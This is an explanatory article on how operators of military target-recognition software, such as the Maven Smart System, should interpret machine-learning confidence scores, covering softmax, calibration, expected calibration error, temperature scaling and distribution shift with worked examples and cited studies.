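# Teaching weapon operators what machine-learning confidence scores mean

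## What a confidence score is

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model attaches to one of its outputs. For example, an operator might see a drone image on which target-recognition software has drawn a box and printed "missile launcher 0.95". The box marks the object's location, the label names the kind of object, and 0.95 is the score. "Operator" here means anyone who uses the software's output to select, check or approve a target, including the analyst who reviews the label and the officer who approves the strike.

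An operator can easily take that number for a 95 percent chance that the object in the box is a missile launcher. Many product manuals teach this reading. In IBM's *Confidence score*, a help page for visual inspection software, a score of 0.75 means 75 percent confidence that the software has identified the object correctly. Planet's *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* tells the satellite-imagery company's customers that the score indicates how likely a detection is to be a true one. A University of Montpellier course on object detection calls the score a probability. This reading is sometimes right, but whether it is depends on facts that the screen doesn't show.

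### How the number arises

The label comes from a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of labels. A detector does the same and also gives the object's position in the image. In both, a neural network puts the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw value, called a logit, for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. A higher logit means only that the image matched that label better, by whatever standard the network learned from its training images.

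Logits are awkward to read, so many classifiers pass them through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₖ, the score of label i is

score of label i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the list has three labels, and an image yields logits of 4.0 for "missile launcher", 1.0 for "fuel truck" and 0.5 for "crane". Raising e to those powers gives 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03 (they come to 1.01 only because of rounding). Had the first logit been 4.4, the screen would show 0.95.

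The formula makes the scores add up to one, so each score depends on which other labels are on the list. Removing "fuel truck" from the list raises the launcher's score from 0.93 to 0.97, even though the image and the other two logits stay the same.

Many detectors instead score each label separately with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The same three logits then give 0.98, 0.73 and 0.62. These need not sum to one, since each is a separate estimate of whether one label applies. In a textbook example from Packt's *Post-processing the boxes*, a single box scores 0.7 for "dog" and 0.8 for "airplane", which no softmax could produce. The example then multiplies both scores by a "box confidence" of 0.5 to get 0.35 and 0.40. *YOLO Object Detection*, a teaching text, explains that the confidence score in the YOLO family of detectors combines the probability that the box contains any object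 with a measure of how well the box fits around it. A badly fitting box can therefore lower the score even when the label is not much in doubt. Different products may also use quite different calculations to arrive at the same score of 0.95.

None of these formulas compares the score with how often outputs with that score are correct. Agreement between the two is called calibration, and it has to be measured separately.

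The software usually shows a box or raises an alert only if the box's score is above a set threshold. Detectors need a threshold because they score many candidate boxes in each image, most of them worthless. *Understand Object Detection*, from Ultralytics, the developer of current YOLO models, gives a default of 0.25 and advises users to lower it where missing an object would be serious. Moving the threshold changes which boxes the operator sees but not their scores. In *How to Change the AI Confidence Level in Survail*, the security-camera vendor SCW describes software that labelled a pallet of cardboard boxes a vehicle. Raising the threshold hid the error, but SCW warns that the same setting would probably also hide a real vehicle that was only partly in view.

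Missed detections are harder to notice than false alarms, because nothing appears on the screen. DrivenData describes software that sorts wildlife-camera videos and discards those it scores as blank. One video of several half-hidden monkeys scored 57 percent for "blank", just over the cut-off, so the software discarded it. An operator with an empty screen knows only that no box scored above the threshold, and the area may still not be clear. When the output may lead to an attack, the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

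### Four things people call confidence

A confidence score applies to a single output, such as one box in one frame. Accuracy, which people also mean when they speak of confidence in a model, applies to the whole model and is the share of its outputs on a set of test images that were right. A model with 90 percent accuracy can give a wrong label a score of 0.99 and a right one a score of 0.55. A score of 0.95 beside a box therefore does not mean that the model was right 95 percent of the time in its tests.

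A system also earns trust through thorough testing across seasons, sensors and terrain, preferably by people who did not build it. No single number expresses this trust, and an untested model can output 0.95 as easily as a tested one. Militaries sometimes deploy systems before such testing is done. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to build a new generation's trust in using them. His argument has some merit, since field use reveals failures that no test range would. But trust built through use is deserved only if someone later checks whether the outputs were correct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military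 system*, which draws on a March 2026 Brennan Center report, the US defence secretary halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, leaving fewer people to do this checking independently.

The last of these is the operator's own certainty, which is a state of mind. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. A person's certainty can rise like this while the model's scores and error rate stay the same. "Confidence score" properly refers only to the number attached to a single output.

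### Hits, misses and false alarms

Accuracy also combines different kinds of error into a single figure. In an invented example, testers run the software on 1,000 objects whose identity they already know, 100 of them missile launchers, and count the objects it flags at a given threshold.

| | Launcher | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct rejections) | 865 |
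| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects the software examines: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
- The hit rate is the share of real targets that the software flags: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5 percent.
- The predictive value is the share of flagged objects that are real targets: 90 of 135, or 67 percent.

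An operator looking at a flagged object needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged objects that are launchers. The hit rate is easy to confuse with it but can't replace it, because the hit rate is calculated only from objects the testers already knew were launchers. Accuracy is an even worse guide. The software classified 945 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 94.5 percent accuracy even though one in three flagged objects is not a launcher.

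All the counts in the table were measured at one threshold. Lowering it would turn some of the 10 misses into hits and some of the 855 correct rejections into false alarms.

The University of Montpellier course counts a detector's prediction as a hit only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by enough. It leaves out correct rejections because an image contains any number of places where the software correctly found nothing. Without a count of correct rejections, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate of the kind shown above. Detector tests therefore tend to report the hit rate and the predictive value, which are technically called recall and precision.

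### Where operators meet such outputs

The main public example is the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to search drone video by computer. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025 and licences in every US combatant command by early 2026, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). NATO acquired its own version in March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025), and the US Army is now bringing Maven into its schools (Stenson, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, 2026). *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026) shows artillery soldiers of the US V Corps using another AI-driven targeting tool under the name Project Talon. "Missile launcher" is also a realistic label, since a press report quoted in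 OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) describes Maven's algorithms locating rocket launchers in Yemen.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the system's screen in detail. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears inside a yellow box. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in the same software. According to Tom's Hardware, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed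 Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief moves a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". Once a human approves, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, the system automatically sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units.

An official told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than a hundred to a thousand, and that language models have since raised it to five thousand. That is a target about every 17 seconds over 24 hours, though many people share the work. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in the 2026 strikes on Iran as unclear.

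It is unclear whether Maven shows its users a confidence score. An article at Vision of Humanity, a peace-research website, states that models beneath the interface assign confidence scores to potential detections, but it cites no official document for this and does not say whether users see the scores. CSIS and Tom's Hardware describe boxes, colours and labels and mention no number, but neither claims to list everything a user sees. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that security classification limits what outsiders can know about such systems.

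Civilian products show confidence scores more openly. Planet lets users of its satellite-imagery viewer filter detections by confidence score, and FlytBase's *AI-R model switching and confidence control* describes a threshold slider, from 0 to 100 percent, in the drone operator's cockpit view. "Missile launcher 0.95" puts a military label on the same kind of display. The score matters even when it is hidden, because a detector with a threshold shows a box only when the score is high enough.

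### The inference

The operator reasons, "The screen shows 0.95, so there is a 95 percent chance that this is a target I may attack." This inference depends on four premises.

1. The score equals the share of such outputs that are right. Of all the outputs that the model scored 0.95 in testing, 95 percent were correct.
2. Today's scene resembles the test data. This failed early in the Ukraine war, when, as Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the American algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks and engineers had to retrain them overnight.
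3. Targets are as common here as in the test data. A stretch of desert can look just like the test images and still hold one launcher where the test set held a hundred.
4. The label settles whether the operator may attack the object.

Premise 1 is about the model's record on test data. Premises 2 and 3 apply that record to where the operator is working now. Premise 4 goes from identifying an object to having permission to destroy it.

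That last step can go wrong even when the software works correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs an October 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were all farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Both sides agree that the object was a vehicle but disagree about who was in it, which a score for "vehicle" does not measure.

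## When a score matches the chance of being right

Premise 1 is true of a model only if the model is calibrated. Formally, this means that for every score p between 0 and 1,

P(label is right | score = p) = p

or in words, the probability that the label is right, given a score of p, is p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the same definition in counts: of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, 80 should be right.

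The definition applies to groups of outputs. A single box labelled "missile launcher" is either right or wrong, and nobody can tell from that box alone whether 0.95 was a fair score. To check, somebody has to collect many boxes with similar scores, find out what the objects were, and count how many labels were right.

A model that uses softmax still needs this counting. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) discusses software that sorts astronomical objects by their light. It says that a low measured calibration error, not the use of softmax, justifies calling the software's outputs probabilities.

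### Reliability tables and calibration error

Testers start with images that the model did not see in training and whose contents they know. They run the model, sort its outputs into bands by score, and count how many in each band were right. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 200 outputs:

| Score | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
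| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

An operator can take this model's 0.6 at face value. Its 0.9 is overconfident, since only 70 percent of those outputs were right.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap between score and share right, with each band weighted by how many outputs fall in it:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

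ECE is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to any particular score. An operator who knew only that the ECE was 0.10 might subtract 0.10 from every score, reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.5, and both readings would be wrong. To interpret a 0.9, the operator needs the row for 0.9. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. If 90 of the outputs scored 0.9 had been right, and 80 of those scored 0.6, the ECE would still be 0.10, but the model would now be underconfident.

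Each row also needs enough cases in it. A medical study, *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026), reports its counts band by band, which makes the difficulty easy to see:

| Average predicted chance | Patients | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0.31 | 18 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 0.74 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 0.87 | 7 | 1.00 |

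The predictions look too low almost everywhere, but the bottom row includes only seven patients. If the true share in that band were only 65 percent, all seven would still show the outcome about one time in twenty (0.65 to the seventh power is 0.049). A target-recognition test with only a few examples of a rare launcher would have the same weakness, probably in the high scores that operators act on.

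Even with plenty of data, the ECE depends somewhat on how the testers draw the bands. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the usual ways of estimating it can be strongly biased, so a small difference between two published figures may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

### Why training inflates scores

Overconfidence arises in a fairly simple way during training. A program shows the network an image with a known label and computes a penalty, called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct label. The launcher image from the previous section, with logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, had a top score of 0.93, so its loss is about 0.08. The program then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many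 times.

Early in training, most of the improvement comes from correcting wrong labels. Eventually the network labels nearly every training image correctly, but the loss still isn't zero, so the adjustments continue. One way to reduce the loss further is to make the logits bigger. Doubling all three to 8.0, 2.0 and 1.0 raises the top score from 0.93 to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.08 to 0.003, without changing the label or making the network any better at recognizing launchers.

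A wrong answer with a score of 0.997 would have a high loss, about 5.7 or more, and a few of those would push the logits back down. But by this stage, the network gets hardly any training images wrong. Later, it makes mistakes on new images, and the inflated logits give those mistakes very high scores.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on small photographs. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29 to 27 percent. Its confidence scores were getting worse even as it chose the right label more often. Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

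Minderer and colleagues note that minimising the loss on unlimited data would, in principle, produce a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration arises because the training set is finite and a large network can fit it almost completely.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is to shrink the logits again after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into scores. With T = 2, the logits 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 become 2.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the scores change as follows:

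| Label | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Fuel truck | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Crane | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Changing the temperature, T, doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so the software still prints "missile launcher" and its accuracy stays the same. A temperature below 1 raises the top score, which helps an underconfident model. Engineers choose T by trying values on labelled images held back from training and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss.

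In Guo and colleagues' tests, this one number cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on a 100-label photograph set from 0.165 to 0.013, and on image tasks it did better than more elaborate corrections.

Rescaling the scores can change which boxes operators see. If the display threshold was 0.80, the launcher box would disappear when its score dropped from 0.93 to 0.72. Engineers who rescale the scores therefore have to reset the threshold too, and somebody has to tell the operators that a 0.72 after the update stands for the same evidence as a 0.93 before it.

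### What recent measurements found

In 2017, Guo and colleagues described modern networks in general as overconfident. That was a fair summary then, and people still often repeat it. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated, especially those that did not use the then-standard convolutional design.

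Since then, some models have erred in the other direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs with a thousand labels, and found that the three newer designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right less often, 81.8 percent of the time, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

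So a rule such as "confidence scores are always a bit too high" would be bad advice for some models. Hekler and colleagues also retrained several designs on four sets of medical images and found that the ImageNet pattern did not carry over. Military target sets probably resemble the medical sets more than ImageNet, with fewer labels, fewer images and one specialised sensor, so calibration results from web photographs are weak evidence about calibration on military targets.

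Published figures exist for military vehicles in radar images. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, trained three networks on images from one viewing angle and tested them on images from steeper angles. The images came from MSTAR, a public set of vehicle radar images that American military research agencies released in the 1990s.

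| Network | Images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet (Guo and colleagues) | Small photographs, 100 labels | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ConvNeXt (Hekler and colleagues) | Web photographs | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (Hekler and colleagues) | Web photographs | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNet (Lee and Kim) | Radar, military vehicles | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18 (Lee and Kim) | Radar, military vehicles | 0.034 | 0.034 |
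| AConvNet (Lee and Kim) | Radar, military vehicles | 0.183 | 0.169 |

For the plain ConvNet, premise 1 was close to true on average. AConvNet, on the same vehicles, had an ECE 17 times as large. It had correctly labelled 98.6 percent of the validation images, which developers use to check a model before its final test, but it labelled only 76.4 percent of the test images correctly. Nothing in its earlier results would have warned the developers. An operator who knows the sensor and the task therefore still knows very little about whether to believe the scores, and somebody has to test the particular model in use.

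Temperature scaling did almost nothing for two of the radar networks and doubled the error of the best one, the ConvNet. Lee and Kim explain that the ConvNet had labelled every validation image correctly, so the loss kept falling as the scores rose, which is also how networks become overconfident in training. The search for a temperature settled on 0.03, which multiplies every logit by about 32. To avoid this, the validation set needs to include some images that the network gets wrong.

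Even the good result may depend heavily on the test set. Classifiers have scored near 99 percent on MSTAR's standard test for years, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many of them do so partly by recognising the ground around the vehicle, which looks alike in the training and test images. In one experiment, removing the background cut a classifier's accuracy from 98 percent to 33 percent, and masking the vehicle instead cut it to 27 percent. Scores calibrated on such a test set may not stay calibrated when the vehicle is on different ground.

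A sensor upgrade that improves detection can make confidence scores less trustworthy. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an experimental person detector real temperature readings alongside the usual infrared picture. It found people slightly better with these readings than with a grayscale imitation of them. But its expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers scrambled the readings between images or removed their absolute scale. The detector was unusual, so the exact figures may not apply to others, but engineers would still have to redo the reliability table after installing such an upgrade.

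None of these measurements comes from a fielded military system.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In the test from the previous section, 100 of 1,000 objects were missile launchers. Software that printed "launcher 0.10" beside every object would have an ECE of zero, because exactly 10 percent of them were launchers, but its scores would not help the operator decide which objects to look at first.

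A classifier can also be very accurate but badly calibrated, such as one that is right 95 percent of the time but always gives a score of 0.60. Engineers can change calibration with almost no effect on accuracy. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a network that forecasts rain. Its ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy went from 79.5 to 79.7 percent.

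Scores can also rank answers well, with right answers tending to score higher than wrong ones, without being calibrated. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on small photographs, and it was right 92.9 percent of the time. When he compared a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrong answer had the lower score about 92 percent of the time. He then used 1,000 labelled images to choose a cut-off based on how evenly the scores were spread over the labels, and accepted only the answers on the confident side of it. That kept 85 percent of the test images, and among those the error rate was 2 percent instead of 7. This was one training run on one set of easy photographs, but a military tester could use the same method, since it requires only counting errors above and below a cut-off and doesn't depend on 0.9 meaning 90 percent.

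Averages cause a subtler problem. Suppose a reliability table shows 200 outputs scored 0.8, of which 160 were right. That is perfect calibration. Splitting the row by label gives a different picture:

| Label, all scored 0.8 | Outputs | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel truck | 150 | 132 | 0.88 |
| Missile launcher | 50 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

When an operator sees "missile launcher 0.8", the label is right only about half the time. The overall table doesn't show this because fuel truck labels are right more often than their scores indicate, and the two errors cancel out in the average. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it applies one T to every output, so lowering the launcher scores would also lower the truck scores, which are already too low.

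Checking scores separately for each viewing condition matters for the same reason. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), on software that maps land cover from optical and radar images, compares cloudy and clear areas and reports that models were consistently overconfident under cloud. Testers sometimes also group a detector's boxes by size and position in the image, according to *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026). For an operator, small, distant vehicles would be an obvious group to check separately.

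Lee and Kim's best radar network had a low average gap, with an ECE of 0.011, but in its worst band the score differed from the share of correct outputs by 0.66. That band must hold less than 2 percent of the test images, because a larger one would have pushed the ECE higher. With so few images, the gap may be partly chance. It would be reasonable to ignore it when comparing networks, but harder to do so when the next strike might depend on an output from that band.

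### When a detection counts as right

A classifier is right when it gives the correct label. A detector must also draw a box that overlaps the true box by a minimum amount, which testers choose. They usually measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by half their width, the overlap is one third. With a correct label, that detection would count as right if testers require an overlap of 0.3 but wrong if they require 0.5. The same detector can therefore look calibrated under the looser rule and overconfident under the stricter one.

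*Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on detectors for self-driving cars, uses two measures of calibration error. The first compares the average score in each band with the share of boxes that match a real object (the predictive value from the previous section). The second multiplies that share by the average overlap between the matched boxes and the real objects, so badly placed boxes lower it. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 90 of them match real launchers, and those 90 overlap the true position by 0.8 on average. The first error is zero, because the score and the share are both 0.9. The second is 0.18, the difference between 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

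Engineers can reasonably prefer the location-aware measure, but if a detector does perfectly on it, its scores no longer show the chance of being right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the ideal score under such measures is the overlap. An operator would then have to read 0.8 as "the box probably fits about this well" rather than "8 in 10 of these are launchers". A manual that calls a detector calibrated should specify which measure was used and how much overlap counted as a match.

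Detectors also produce many low-scoring boxes, which can dominate the average. If 1,000 boxes score 0.02 and 20 of them are right, that band is perfectly calibrated. If another 100 boxes score 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the overall ECE is only 0.018, even though the scores the operator is likely to see are 0.20 too high on average. A fair test applies the display threshold first and calculates the error on the remaining boxes.

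A reliability table for a detector lists only the boxes the detector drew, so a launcher it missed completely isn't in any row.

### "59 percent likely hostile"

In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks essay, military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson argue for teaching soldiers probability. They imagine a soldier whose small drone finds three men a kilometre away and gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. One soldier might treat that as a coin toss and another as practically certain. Eichler and Thompson want both to understand that such a group will be hostile in 59 cases out of 100. They propose classes in statistics and psychology, and specialists in each unit who can explain the software.

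Much of this is sensible. A soldier who understands probability won't round 59 percent up to a yes, and won't stop using the software the first time a group turns out to be harmless. The authors compare these mistakes with reactions to forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election, when many people took a 30 percent chance of a Trump victory to mean he would lose, then blamed the forecasters when he won.

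The essay never mentions calibration, but the "59 out of 100" reading depends on it. That reading holds only if someone has collected many groups that the software scored near 0.59 and found that about 59 percent of them were hostile. Roughly 115 such groups would bring the margin of error down to 9 percentage points, enough to tell 59 percent from an even chance with reasonable confidence. If only 30 percent had been hostile, a soldier well trained in probability would still expect 59 percent, and the training would have made him more confident in the wrong number.

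The testers would also have to know which groups really were hostile. For vehicles, they can park a launcher on a test range and record where it is. Hostility is much harder to establish afterwards, especially for people who were never stopped or questioned, or who died in a strike. The testers might instead rely on the judgement of analysts who had watched the video. A calibrated 0.59 would then mean that analysts would call 59 of 100 such groups hostile, whether or not the analysts were right. Eichler and Thompson write that the group "will be deemed hostile", which fits this weaker reading better than the one they want to teach.

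Even a sound test would support the lesson only where the people and surroundings resembled the test's and hostile groups were about as common. The essay draws a comparison with election forecasts, which anyone can check by gathering all the times a forecaster gave a candidate a 70 percent chance and counting the wins. The soldier needs an equivalent record for the drone but lacks one, and the unit specialists the essay proposes would be the natural people to keep it.

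### Confidence that language models state

A language model can write a confidence level with its answer, such as "90 percent sure" or "very likely". It generates this phrase as text, like the rest of the answer, so unlike the scores described so far, the phrase need not come from a softmax over target labels. The official who spoke to Manson said language models are already used in targeting work, so operators may well see such phrases.

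Testers can check stated confidence with the same kind of table. They collect all the answers where the model wrote "90 percent" and count how many were right. They can also check verbal phrases by giving each one its own row. The row for "very likely" then shows how often that model is right when it uses the phrase.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) compared how confident models that take both images and text said they were with how often they were right. Most were overconfident over a wide range of stated values, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on all the tasks. Models trained to reason about images generally did better than models trained to reason in text or simply to follow instructions. This ranking is of little use to an operator today, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and the tasks included mathematics problems with pictures, which are very different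 from drone video. But it probably remains true that two models can both write "90 percent sure" and differ greatly in how often they are right.

If a detector prints "missile launcher 0.60" and a language model's summary of the output reads "launcher identified with high confidence", the operator can't tell whether "high confidence" restates the 0.60, reflects other evidence, or is just a common phrase in such reports. The summary should include the detector's score unchanged, and any confidence the language model expresses in its own words needs a separate reliability table.

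## Scores on unfamiliar scenes, unknown objects and decoys

Premise 2 is that today's scene resembles the test data. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, described an experiment in which the scene changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set. He was more worried that "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

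The public evidence for this often-cited story is thin. Defense One relies on Simpson's remarks and cites no test report, and the Air Force does not seem to have published one. The number of images is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so an outsider can't tell which change caused the drop in performance. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the 25 percent figure came from "real conditions", but Defense One's account mentions only a test.

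The meaning of the 90 percent is also unclear. Simpson's words suggest that the software gave its outputs scores of about 0.9. If so, a reliability table for the second sensor would show a score of 0.90 beside a share right of 0.25, a gap of 0.65. But the phrase "success rate" in the headline could mean that the developers had measured 90 percent accuracy on the first sensor and expected the same on the second. In that case, the scores on the second sensor are unknown.

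Engineers call any difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. If a shift cuts accuracy from 90 to 25 percent and the scores fall with it, the operator sees scores around 0.25 and knows not to rely on the model's answers. The shift is dangerous when the scores stay high, because they no longer warn the operator that the answers are often wrong. Engineers therefore need to know whether the scores fall when accuracy does.

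### Why weak evidence can still score 0.93

Softmax compares the labels only with one another. Suppose the launcher image from the first section matched every label much less well, so that each of its logits was lower by 8. The scores would not change:

| Label | Logit | Softmax score | Logit after subtracting 8 | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 4.0 | 0.93 | −4.0 | 0.93 |
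| Fuel truck | 1.0 | 0.05 | −7.0 | 0.05 |
| Crane | 0.5 | 0.03 | −7.5 | 0.03 |

Subtracting 8 from every raw score z leaves the confidence scores unchanged, because e^(z − 8) equals e^z × e^(−8) and the factor e^(−8) cancels from the numerator and denominator. An operator can therefore see the same 0.93 whether the object looks a lot like a launcher or looks like nothing on the list, with a launcher as the least bad match.

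Training does not correct this, because the loss depends only on the score of the correct label, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change that score. The network is therefore not penalized for producing high logits on an image that resembles none of its labels.

In detectors that use the sigmoid function instead, the same subtraction lowers the launcher's score from 0.98 to 0.02, and the box disappears from the screen. This is an advantage, because such a detector can reject every label at once. But it will do so only if the network produces low logits for the unfamiliar object. The network learned to do that from the background in its training images, such as trees, roofs and civilian cars. An object unlike any of those may share enough features with a launcher to get a high logit, and sigmoid will turn that into a high score, just as softmax would.

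Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a more general result in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019). A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

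If all of an input's values are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the logits and the gaps between them change in proportion to the distance travelled. With two labels and a gap that grows by 1 for each unit of distance, the top score is 0.73 at a distance of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99995 at 10. Hein and colleagues showed that, for almost every starting input and under a mild condition on the network's weights, the top score approaches 1. The output therefore looks more certain as the input moves further from the training data. Temperature scaling only slows this down, because it divides the gap by a fixed number and the gap keeps growing.

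The theorem shows that such networks have no built-in tendency to become less certain on strange inputs, so engineers who want that behaviour have to add it. It does not show that every strange photograph will score 0.99, because pixel values have a maximum and no camera can produce an image arbitrarily far from the training images. To make their networks less certain on strange inputs, Hein and colleagues also trained them to give low scores on noise images. This lowered the scores on many unfamiliar images with little loss of accuracy on familiar ones.

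### A known object in new conditions

The mildest case is a type of launcher that the software was trained to recognize, but seen in snow, through haze, or by a new sensor. The correct label is still one of the software's options, but the score may be less reliable.

In the standard early measurement, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues took classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions degraded by blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell as severity rose, but the confidence scores did not fall as far, so calibration got worse. Good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on degraded ones. The networks are now old and software-made fog only approximates real fog, but the result is why a reliability table needs to record the conditions in which testers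 made it.

In Lee and Kim's more recent radar experiment, the networks faced steeper viewing angles in the test than in training, and the damage to calibration varied greatly from one network to another. If nearly all of AConvNet's calibration error was overconfidence, its average score was about 0.95 (its accuracy of 0.764 plus the error of 0.183), while about one label in four was wrong. This result is less dramatic than Simpson's story, but its method is published. The plain ConvNet stayed well calibrated on average under the same change of angle.

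A change of conditions does not always make the scores unreliable, and an operator can't tell from the change alone whether it has. The 2026 work on land-cover mapping, which found overconfidence under cloud, is consistent with the AConvNet result. So is the finding that radar classifiers rely partly on the ground around a vehicle. A network that has learned to recognise launchers partly by the sand around them may have little useful information when a launcher stands on snow.

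Small changes in an image can also affect scores. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately and might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The boxes flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. The object had not changed between frames. Such flicker suggests that the scores are close to the threshold or that tiny differences in the image are changing them a lot. Later displays that smooth the boxes over time would be easier to watch but would remove this clue.

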